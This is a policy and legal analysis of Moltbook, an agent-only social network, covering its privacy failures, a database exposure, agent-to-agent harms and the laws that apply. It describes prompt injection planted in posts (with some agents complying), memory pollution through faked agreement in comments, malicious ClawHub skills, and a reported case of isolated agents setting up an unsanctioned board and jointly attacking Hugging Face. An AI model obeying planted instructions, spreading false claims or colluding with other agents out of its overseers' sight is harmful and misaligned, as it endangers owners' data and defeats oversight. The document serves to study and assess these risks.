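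Moltbook's policy offered users the right to delete their accounts and data, and gave an email address for requests. But OX Security, which sells security products, reports in *The hottest website on the internet is violating privacy at scale* that the site had no function for deleting an account and that the email address did not exist. The article, which gives Moltbook 1.6 million users, seems to date from the site's first weeks, so Meta may have fixed both problems since. Deleting a single post may not erase its text either. The records that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected include a field for whether a post is deleted, which suggests that Moltbook keeps at least an entry for posts it has taken down.

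Then there are the copies of the whole feed. Anyone can read Moltbook's public pages without logging in, and several research groups have downloaded them in bulk. Brach and colleagues compared the published collections:

- Moltbook-Crawl (760,000 posts) and the Observatory Archive (2.73 million posts, updated continuously) contain the posts as captured.
- TrustAIRLab's collection (44,000 posts) leaves out the authors' handles but makes no other changes.
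- MoltNet and MoltGraph publish agents' activity histories and network data derived from the posts, without the full archive.
- The Moltbook Files (232,000 posts) masks the patterns described above but keeps the authors' names and account numbers.

Zerhoudi and colleagues have also published their own corpus. They justify this partly by saying that agents' identifiers are pseudonymous and do not correspond to individual people. That is hard to accept, because nearly every agent that posts carries its owner's X handle, even if the agent's own name is invented.

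People who find their personal data in the Moltbook Files can request its removal through a form, which Brach and colleagues promise to act on within 30 days. They remove the data from the next version of the dataset, so anyone who downloaded an earlier version still has it. They also trained language models on the posts and released the models, which a later correction to the dataset would not change. Their arrangement is still better than most, because private scrapers offer no way to request removal.

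### The exposed database

In its first days Moltbook did not keep even its private data private. Researchers at Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every browser. Moltbook used Supabase, a database service designed so that this key can safely be public, as long as the developer turns on row-level security, the rules that limit which records a visitor can see. Moltbook's developer had not. Anyone with the key could read and change the whole database, about 4.75 million records. (The privacy policy described the database as self-hosted and did not mention Supabase.)

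The exposed data included:

- **1.5 million API keys**, one for every registered agent. CIPPIC describes them as keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and GitHub, but this seems to be a mistake, since the record that Wiz published shows a key for Moltbook itself. A stolen key gave control of the agent's Moltbook account, not of its owner's computer.
- **About 35,000 email addresses.** One table held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers, so most of those affected may never have had an agent on the site. Another table held the details of the 17,000 or so owners. Wiz does not explain how the two add up to 35,000, but perhaps many owners had no email address on record.
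- **4,060 private conversations between agents**, stored without encryption. Some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text.

The conversations are the most relevant evidence on data flows because they show that secrets were already passing between accounts before any outsider looked. Wiz says in one place that agents shared the OpenAI keys and in another that users did, so it is unclear whether the owners knew their keys had been shared.

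Outsiders could also alter what agents read. After Moltbook closed off the sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit public posts, and it changed one to confirm this. An intruder could have used the same access to plant instructions for agents to follow. Moltbook promptly blocked editing after the test.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the repair took four rounds. Moltbook had secured the tables of agents and owners by 23:29, the private messages by 00:13 and the public posts by 00:44. Wiz then found more open tables, including the list of early-access sign-ups, and Moltbook closed those by 01:00 on 1 February, a little over three hours after the first message. Wiz says that it deleted the data it had accessed. Its report doesn't establish whether anyone else had copied the tables earlier, so it remains unknown who else received the 35,000 addresses.

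404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, published on 31 January, concerns the same flaw. Its source was the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, who, according to Wiz, had found the same Supabase error independently. 404 Media also checked the exposure itself. In Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, which relays the 404 Media report, O'Reilly lists the exposed items as API keys, claim tokens, verification codes and links to owners. Wiz found the first three together in its sample record of an agent. Wiz and 404 Media therefore describe the same incident, which should be counted as one breach. Wiz also reports that emails and private messages were exposed and that posts could be edited.

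### Was this just an ordinary security failure?

The Moltbook breach itself is weak evidence about agent-only platforms as a class, because almost any website might have made the same mistake. Wiz traces the breach to a single database setting and calls exposed keys a recurring problem in applications that people build by directing an AI assistant, as Schlicht did. Wiz had found comparable weaknesses at the AI company DeepSeek and at Base44, a tool for building apps. A gardening forum built in the same way would have leaked its members' emails and messages just as easily. The breach is, however, good evidence that Moltbook's operator was careless in January.

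A well-secured database would have protected the emails, keys and private messages, but not Daniel's details. Moltbook published the post about him on purpose, and everything that happened to his details afterwards was part of the site's normal operation.

Some of this also happens on sites for people. If Ruth had written about her brother's illness on Reddit herself, strangers could still have read the post, archives could still have copied it, and deleting it would have been just as unreliable. When agents talk to one another, the data can also end up in other agents' memory files and with more model companies, but this is a difference of degree. The bigger difference is that when Ruth's agent writes the post unprompted, no person has a reason for writing it, and no person knows what it reveals until somebody happens to read it. If Ruth had written it, she would have known what she was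 revealing and why, and Daniel could have asked her to explain herself.

This part of the case would hold however much security improved, but the evidence of serious harm is thin. That evidence consists of a plausible mechanism, a simulation that probably exaggerates how often agents disclose personal data, and pattern searches that found modest amounts of it and could not have detected the kind that matters most here. The argument also concerns open-ended posting to unknown readers and doesn't extend to all traffic between agents. When one company's agent asks another's for a quote over A2A, the recipient is known and the request has an obvious purpose, so both firms have a starting point for dealing with the problem if the message contains a detail it shouldn't.

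## What harms can spread from one agent to another?

Daniel's diagnosis ended up on a stranger's computer because another agent saved the post about him as a scheduling tip. False claims and hidden instructions can spread the same way, when an agent reads another agent's post and sometimes saves it to memory. On live services, researchers have found planted instructions, malicious skills and one case in which hundreds of agents joined the same attack. They have also seen agents remember false claims, develop shared biases and learn to spread disinformation for approval, but in experiments rather than on live services.

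### Why tests on a single agent can miss a harm

When a developer tests an agent alone, the agent usually starts with an empty memory and deals only with the tester. In a network, agents respond to one another's writing, so a tendency too small to notice in one reply can grow over many exchanges.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a simple game to show that a convention can spread through a group of agents. The researchers put 24 copies of the same language model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group. The researchers tried four models, and with each one the whole group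 came to use a single letter.

The more important result comes from a version with only two letters, Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically no different from chance. By an agent's third round the figure was 56.3%, and the groups then tended to settle on M. The bias came from how the model used its memories. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent with the opposite history chose Q in only 45.1% of cases, although the two rates would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. A tester could find this bias in a single agent, but only by thinking to supply those particular memories.

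Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had agreed on. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, so it amounts to one agent.

A preference for M harms nobody, and the game rewarded agents for agreeing. Moltbook doesn't reward agents for matching one another, and Li, Li and Zhou found that its posts were not converging. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but weak evidence that harmful conventions are forming on Moltbook.

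### Instructions planted in posts

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as content but follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as a single stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In a chatbot, the result may be only a bad answer, but an agent with access to files and accounts may act on the instruction.

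People have tried this on Moltbook. For *When Agents Talk*, researchers at 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days, and it marked 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were in a "manipulative" category that included flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human talk, and the researchers acknowledge that this category may be too broad. They classed 3,378 posts (1.48%) as malicious. Some were attempts to obtain API keys, and others urged agents to install untrusted skills or send their traffic through a stranger's server. The malicious category is also mixed, and its second-largest cluster consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse.

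One person can produce a large share of this material. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in one minute. Some imitated system messages to make agents upvote and follow. Moltbook has since introduced its puzzle for agents, which might make the same flood harder to produce now.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that could prompt another agent to act. It looked for signs such as imperatives and commands, so it also counted helpful advice. Although this percentage is similar to the previous study's, the two figures don't confirm each other because they measure quite different things.

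Whether agents obeyed is harder to establish. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching to find attacks in nine days of Moltbook data, then examined the responses. About 4.9% complied, 7.5% warned about the post or reported it, and 17% discussed it as a philosophical question. But an agent can write that it will do something without doing it, and a public reply reveals little about what happened on the owner's computer. *When Agents Talk* measured what agents were exposed to, but it also did not check whether any attack succeeded.

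Zhang, Mei and colleagues also report that attack posts averaged 309.3 points, about six times the average of 51.3 for normal posts, and conclude that Moltbook's ranking amplifies attacks. This comparison is shaky because four posts, all urging agents toward "autonomy" or hostility to humans, received about 2.77 million points, which is probably more than half of the total for attack posts on the paper's figures. One of the four had 730,718 upvotes, although the dataset contained only 27,269 agents. Another post in the data described a flaw that could inflate scores. Faked votes may explain much of the gap, although they would still have put these posts in front of more agents.

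### False claims that agents remember

A post can cause harm without containing an instruction, by making a false claim that an agent later repeats to its owner as advice. This is called memory pollution when the claim enters the agent's memory, either in the current session or in a file the agent keeps.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied how this could happen to OpenClaw agents that read posts in the background. OpenClaw ran its heartbeat visits in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a post the agent read overnight could still be in its working text the next morning, even though the owner had never seen it. If the owner then asked the agent to save anything useful, the agent might copy a claim from the post into MEMORY.md without recording its source.

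The researchers built a private replica of Moltbook to avoid exposing real agents to false information. They ran five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and wrote nine misleading posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial services with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. After an agent read one of these posts in the background, the researchers gave it a related task, as an owner might. Another language model judged whether the answer followed the false claim.

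When the task came in the same session, the false claim misled agents in up to 61% of cases. Agreement in the comments had more influence than a moderator's name on the post. This is a risk on a site where one person can run many accounts, because agreement is much easier to fake than authority. Personality also mattered. When a post had both agreeing comments and a moderator's name, the agent whose owner file made it sceptical was misled in 16.7% of cases, compared with 61.1% for the bold agent.

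The researchers then tested whether the claim survived into a new session, where only saved memory could carry it over. They varied how strongly the "owner" asked the agent to save things. They also compared an agent sent to read the misleading post with one that browsed a feed where that post was one in twenty. The table gives the results for agents without web search.

| What the owner asked the agent to save | Saved the claim (sent to the post) | Misled later (sent to the post) | Saved the claim (one post in 20) | Misled later (one post in 20) |
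|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting, mentioned casually | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned, as a polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Useful findings, after a review of the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The 76% figure is prominent in the paper's abstract, but the last column is closer to ordinary browsing. Its percentages are consistent with 45 trials per row (five agents and nine posts), so 17.8% would mean eight misled answers. Differences of a few points between rows could easily be chance. Web search reduced the 75.6% to 42.2% and the 17.8% to 11.1%, but some agents didn't use it or trusted the false claim anyway.

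These rates may not apply to agents running today. The experiment used one model and the 24 January version of OpenClaw, and a later update removed some background turns from the session's record. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and the owner's conversation share the same memory.

The experiment also follows a false claim only from a post into one agent and then into that agent's advice to its owner. It doesn't test whether the agent would post the claim again for others to read. This seems likely to happen sometimes, because agents draw on their memory when they write. If it does, the second post could look like independent confirmation of the first, and the experiment suggests that apparent agreement misleads agents most.

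### Scams in the ClawHub marketplace

An agent can also pick up harmful instructions by installing them as a skill. In early February, the security firm Koi Security disclosed ClawHavoc, a large campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed malware that collected passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required little more than an instruction file and an account at least a week old.

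The fraud targeted people as well as agents. *ASTELD* (2026) describes fake error messages that led users to install the malware themselves. It reports that Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. The security company Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. The highest count is 1,184, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes to twelve publisher accounts, one of which published 677.

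Counts of malicious skills depend partly on the method used. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 confirmed by hand in an older copy of ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their software had flagged, and they counted republished copies separately. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study that ran three scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss a skill written entirely in ordinary sentences that tell an agent to do something harmful. These figures don't measure how many people lost passwords or money.

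ClawHub is a shop for software, not an agent-only platform, so closing Moltbook would leave it open. But Moltbook can help malicious skills spread. *When Agents Talk* found posts there that invited agents to install skills from unknown servers. Malicious skills were also among the most common topics of heavily discussed posts, so agents that visited the site could read about the danger.

### Competing for approval

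Disinformation can also increase without an attacker, if a model learns to please an audience with it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news.

For the social media task, a model wrote competing posts about the same news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different life stories, who commented on the posts and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the post with the most votes. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. Each model trained on 1,024 articles and was tested on 1,024 new ones, with instructions to remain truthful and keep to the source.

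With the second kind of training, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in about 57.5% of comparisons. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which the abstract reports as an increase of 188.6%. GPT-4o was used to identify disinformation, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 18 of the 20 posts they checked. Some of the errors were small. In the paper's example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78.

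That increase is the most dramatic result in the study, but it did not occur with Llama, whose posts also became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across both models and both kinds of training, disinformation on social media rose by an average of 71.1% with the first set of readers, but by only 9.2% when El and Zou instead described the readers by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased more consistently, with both audiences. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful despite its instructions, but not that it always will.

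The simulated audience resembles Moltbook's voters only loosely. Both are language models, but El and Zou's readers were imitating people, and each had to choose between posts about the same article. A Moltbook agent looks through a feed on many subjects and may not vote at all. The rise in upvotes after Moltbook's March rewrite suggests that an agent's checklist also affects how often it votes.

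A bigger difference is that El and Zou used the votes to retrain the model, whereas karma on Moltbook doesn't change the language model behind an agent. An owner who wants more karma could still rewrite the agent's instructions, or the agent could save a note about what was popular. Either could push the agent in the same direction, but El and Zou tested neither.

Votes on Moltbook can do harm more directly, by determining what other agents see, even if the agents that wrote the posts learn nothing from the votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites another that found voting had made cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos prominent.

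### The Hugging Face message board

In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents on the board reached some goals that they could not have reached alone.

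This is much stronger evidence of joint harm than anything researchers have found on Moltbook, but it doesn't come from a platform opened for agents. Moltbook has an operator who publishes rules and can remove accounts, and the agents' owners choose to let them meet other agents. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart, and the public could not read what they wrote. Those agents also belonged to one company and were working on similar tests, which gave them a common goal. Moltbook's agents have many owners with different aims, so they have less reason to work together, although one person with many accounts could give them one.

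The incident is therefore a reason to worry about agents that communicate, but a poor argument against agent-only platforms in particular. The agents set up the board themselves, so a rule about who may open such a platform would not have applied.

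## Which existing laws already apply?

The law can regulate an agent-only platform only through a person or company, usually its owner or operator. The main laws do not mention such platforms, and whether each one applies depends on how well a definition written for people fits a program that posts by itself. The key term is "controller" in European data protection law, "user" in online safety law, and "information content provider" in American law. No court seems to have decided what these terms mean for a site like Moltbook, so the best guidance comes from older cases about people and ordinary websites.

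### Who is the data controller when an agent posts?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places its main duties on the data controller, which Article 4(7) defines as the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed. An agent is neither a person nor a body, so it cannot be a controller even if it alone chose what to post. The United Kingdom has kept a very similar law.

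A court would probably treat Ruth, the invented translator whose agent told Moltbook about her brother Daniel's chemotherapy, as a controller, though the point is open. She installed the agent, gave it her email and connected it to a public site. She could argue that she decided only that her agent should take part in a forum, and that nobody decided to publish Daniel's diagnosis. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that someone can be a controller without seeing the data, as long as they influence the processing for their own purposes. Ruth's argument would also let anyone escape the law by handing a task to software and not reading the result.

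The GDPR exempts private individuals who process personal data for "purely personal or household" activity. *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, the official explanation reproduced on gdpr-info.eu, says this covers letters, address books and some social networking if there is no link to professional or commercial activity. An owner who uses her agent to promote a business is therefore not exempt.

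Ruth has no commercial motive, but a 2003 case suggests that the exemption would not cover her agent's post either. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had put up web pages about her colleagues there, and mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover publication on the internet to an indefinite number of people, and that the remark about the foot was health data, which has extra protection. The ruling concerned an earlier law with the same wording. Moltbook's pages are just as public, and disclosing chemotherapy is more serious than disclosing a foot injury.

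The table shows how the rules would probably apply as Daniel's details move from Ruth's inbox to other people's computers.

| What happens to the details | Likely controller | Does the household exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's agent reads the email to plan her week | Ruth | Probably |
| The agent posts them on Moltbook | Ruth, probably jointly with Moltbook | Probably not |
| The agent sends them to one other agent in a private message | Ruth | Unclear: it resembles a letter, but to a stranger's program |
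| Moltbook stores and displays the post | Moltbook | No |
| A private owner's agent saves them in its memory file | That owner | Perhaps, while the file stays private |
| A university archives the feed | The university | No |

Moltbook cannot rely on its users' exemption, because the same recital keeps the law in force for companies that provide the means for household processing. A recent judgment may also give operators heavier duties. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was itself a controller. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether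 the advertiser was the person described. If not, it should have refused the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied.

If that reasoning extends to discussion sites, Moltbook would have to catch a post about Daniel's illness before it appeared. A language model could screen posts for health information, but Moltbook would also need to find out whether Daniel had consented, and it usually has only someone else's X handle. Moltbook could reply that a forum differs from a marketplace. The court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company reuse advertisements for its own commercial purposes.

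### Security, breach notice and erasure

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. Leaving a database of private messages open to any visitor would be hard to defend under that standard. A controller must also report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Wiz alerted Moltbook on 31 January, so a report would have been due by 3 February. Some of the private messages contained credentials, which would be a reason to warn the owners too.

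It is less certain whether Moltbook owed these duties in January. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers services to people there, but a website doesn't meet that test just because Europeans can open it. Moltbook was then a small American site. Meta has a large European business, so it would find it much harder to argue that the GDPR doesn't cover Moltbook now.

The right to erasure would matter most to Daniel. He could ask both Ruth and Moltbook to delete the post. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. Moltbook could pass on the request through the checklist that agents fetch.

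But the copies that are hardest to trace are also among those over which Daniel has the weakest rights. A stranger who keeps his details in a private memory file may have no duty to delete them, because the household exemption could cover her. Research archives can sometimes refuse if deletion would seriously impair the research.

The household exemption does not cover companies whose staff use these services. *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that employees may run agents without telling the IT department, which then cannot say what personal data the company holds or answer people who ask for theirs. A company may have to hand over an agent's logs and memories in a lawsuit, although the firm notes that these can be incomplete. It adds that a Moltbook post may count as public disclosure of an invention, and the company can lose patent rights as a result.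 It advises employers to keep Moltbook and OpenClaw off work devices unless somebody has approved and secured them.

### Does a forum for programs have users?

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates websites that store and publish information at the request of a "recipient of the service", meaning a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent isn't a recipient, but an owner who connects her agent to Moltbook is, because she is using the site through a tool, much as a company uses software to schedule its posts. People who only read are recipients too, so an agent-only forum with human visitors has recipients in the legal sense even if no person ever writes there.

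The phrase "at the request of" is difficult to apply to agents. Ruth's general request that Moltbook host whatever her agent wrote probably satisfies it. An agent that opened an account without its owner's knowledge would be a harder case, because no person would have asked for its posts to be hosted.

If the Act applies, Moltbook must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain its decision when it removes a post. Small firms are exempt from some of the further duties. Moltbook may have qualified for this exemption before Meta bought it, and the Act lets a firm keep it for up to twelve months after the firm stops being small.

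The Act also shields a host from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about, unless the person posting acts under the host's "authority or control". A claimant could cite the checklist that agents follow as evidence of this. The argument would probably fail for most posts, since owners can edit or delete the checklist and Moltbook doesn't choose what the posts are about. It would be much stronger if Moltbook used the checklist to make agents publish a particular claim.

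The Act's strictest rules cover only services with at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), a written answer to parliament from the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, explains how these rules might apply to agents. Very large platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can arise from fake accounts and bots that spread illegal content or disinformation. Aerdts calls the Act only "possibly" relevant. Moltbook is probably far too small for these rules, since operators may leave bots out of the count and it would need tens of millions of European readers to qualify. The rules are more likely to matter when agents carry material from Moltbook to a site such as Facebook or X.

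The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 fits agents better because Parliament wrote it with bots in mind. It covers services on which one user can encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared, including by means of "software or an automated tool", so a post by Ruth's agent counts as Ruth's content. Some posts are illegal only if the author had a certain intention, which is hard to establish for a program. Under the Act, the operator must instead consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This test determines whether the operator should treat the post as illegal, not whether the person committed a crime.

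Moltbook would come under the Act if it had a significant number of British users, targeted the British market, or posed a material risk of significant harm to people in Britain. It would then have to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a private channel such as Moltline, because messages that only agents open may never be "encountered" by a user, unless an owner counts as reading whatever her agent reads.

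In February, the British government announced that it would make chatbots such as ChatGPT comply with the rules on illegal content (Ziady, 2026, *Europe’s privacy watchdog launches ‘large-scale’ probe into Elon Musk’s X*, CNN). A chatbot that answers one person in private can fall outside a law about sharing between users, because it does not show that person's content to anyone else. A public forum cannot avoid the law on that ground, because its posts are visible to others.

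### The EU AI Act and its duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but it does not currently forbid platforms "without human oversight", because it has not taken effect and will cover only high-risk systems. According to Aerdts, the requirement means that people must understand what a system can do, monitor how it works and be able to stop it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

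A discussion forum is in neither group. The sensitive areas include education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. Most of Moltbook is not an AI system under the Act, because it is a database and a website that sorts posts by votes according to fixed rules. Its moderating agent, Clawd Clawderberg, is an AI system, but removing spam is not a listed use.

An individual agent can still be high-risk because of its other work. Aerdts gives the example of an assistant that grades pupils. A school using one would need human oversight of the grading, but not of any posts the agent made on Moltbook.

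Other parts of the Act already apply but fit Moltbook awkwardly:

- **Disclosure.** A provider must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Aerdts includes agents that comment on the internet by themselves. On Moltbook it is obvious, because the site presents every account as an agent. The documented deception there runs the other way, with people posing as agents, and the Act has no rule against that.
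- **Manipulation.** The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. A post that tricks an agent into revealing a password manipulates a program. The owner may suffer the harm, but nobody has distorted her behaviour.
- **Powerful models.** Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Aerdts mentions far-reaching autonomy and the ability to work with other software as capabilities that could create such risks. These duties reach the agents' underlying models, but they fall on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

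Two exemptions narrow the Act further. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have the duties of a "deployer", and free open-source systems such as OpenClaw are exempt from most of the Act unless they fall under the bans, the disclosure rules or the high-risk rules. Leaving Moltbook's posts unchecked therefore does not by itself break the AI Act.

### Consumer protection in the United States

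The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its nearest substitute is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that breaks its privacy promises deceives consumers. OX Security found that Moltbook's practice did not match its promise of deletion, and the Commission has pursued other companies for this kind of mismatch.

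Poor security can also be an unfair practice, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. The Commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The people whose agents used Moltbook could not have known that its database was open, but substantial injury would be harder to prove because nobody has shown that a criminal copied the data.

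States have their own consumer protection laws, and two recent cases suggest how they might use them. AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses* describes suits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026 over Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had produced sexualised images of real people. Virginia's complaint focuses on how the companies designed and marketed Grok, including instructions to "assume good intent". A state could similarly challenge Moltbook's checklist as a design choice by the operator. It would need comparable evidence of harm to consumers, and so far there is none.

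### Section 230 when the author is an agent

If an agent on Moltbook falsely accused a company of fraud and the company sued, Moltbook would rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects American websites from liability for what others post. Courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider", which the law defines as any "person or entity" responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information.

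If the owner dictated the accusation, Moltbook has the same protection as Reddit. If the agent composed it unprompted, the agent is neither a person nor, on the usual reading, an entity. Moltbook would argue that the accusation came from the owner, who configured the agent, or from the company whose model produced the words. Either answer would probably satisfy a court, because the test is meant to separate a website's own content from everyone else's, and Moltbook did not write the accusation.

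The protection is weaker where a website helps to create the illegal part of a post. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, had no immunity for a questionnaire that required users to state preferences about sex and family status, which housing law restricted. In its checklist, Moltbook encourages agents to post and be sociable but doesn't ask them to accuse anyone. Sites that give only general encouragement like this have usually kept their immunity. Moltbook would not have that immunity for posts by its own agent, Clawd Clawderberg.

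Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect companies for text that their own AI generates, but courts have not settled the question. It matters little to Moltbook at present, because the models belong to other companies, but it could matter a great deal to Meta's next project. UNN's *Zuckerberg wants to create a giant online network of AI agents* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that Meta's chief executive described a plan for its personal agents, called Muse, to communicate with one another. Meta would then supply both the platform and the agents, so it could hardly claim that every message came from somebody else.

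The accused company could sue the owner instead, but American defamation law requires that the owner be at fault in some way. A public figure must show that the owner knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An owner who never saw the post did not know its claim was false, and a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. A private person usually needs to show only negligence, which might include letting an unreliable agent publish posts unchecked.

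The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. A Moltbook post has many more readers than one chat, so a case about one could end differently. Still, it is quite possible for a false accusation to do real damage without anyone being liable.

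### Free speech

The First Amendment limits only what American governments can do, so it would not stop Meta from closing Moltbook. If Congress or a state tried to close it, the agents would have no rights to assert, but their owners and readers might.

An owner who writes a message and has her agent post it is using the agent as a tool, like a printing press, and a court would almost certainly protect her speech. Her claim weakens the less she contributes to the wording. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' right to moderate content, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still expresses its own views if it hands moderation decisions to an AI tool. She suggested that the link to a human choice might become too weak. The same doubt applies to an owner who tells her agent only to go and socialise. But choosing an agent's personality and subject is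 a creative decision, so an owner who spends hours refining them has a better claim than one who installed the skill and forgot about it.

Readers can claim a right to receive posts regardless of who wrote them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling rested on the addressees' right to receive the material, whatever rights the foreign senders had. People who read Moltbook out of curiosity or study it could make the same argument about agents' posts.

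Courts have not fully accepted that argument for AI. In May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive information. But the judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and if it isn't, that right may not help the company.

The government can regulate even protected speech. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, accepting that the government had an important interest in protecting Americans' data from a foreign adversary. A law aimed at leaks of personal data or stolen credentials on agent-only platforms would have a similar justification, though without the national security concern. A law that closed the platforms because agents write disturbing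 things about humans would be much more vulnerable to challenge, since it would target the content.

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to receive information, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. A European government would have more room to act, though it would still have to explain why a milder measure, such as better security, would not be enough.

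### Can Moltbook make owners solely responsible?

The January terms, which made agents responsible for their posts, were close to meaningless. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, claiming in effect that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

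Moltbook's March terms abandon that idea. They make users "solely responsible" for their agents' "actions or omissions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* (2026). According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a brief summary of a report by The Verge, the clause applies even if the agent acts autonomously and no one intended the result. The terms also set a minimum age of 13 and, as Digital Today noted, disclaim any guarantee that AI-generated content is reliable. Owners reportedly had to accept the new terms before their agents could get new API keys.

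A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The clause gives Meta a reason to refuse Ruth's claims and perhaps to recover from her any losses her agent causes. Daniel did not agree to the clause, so it cannot take away any claim he has against Moltbook, and he would need some other legal ground to sue Ruth. The GDPR explicitly lets people exercise their data rights against either of two joint controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed between themselves.

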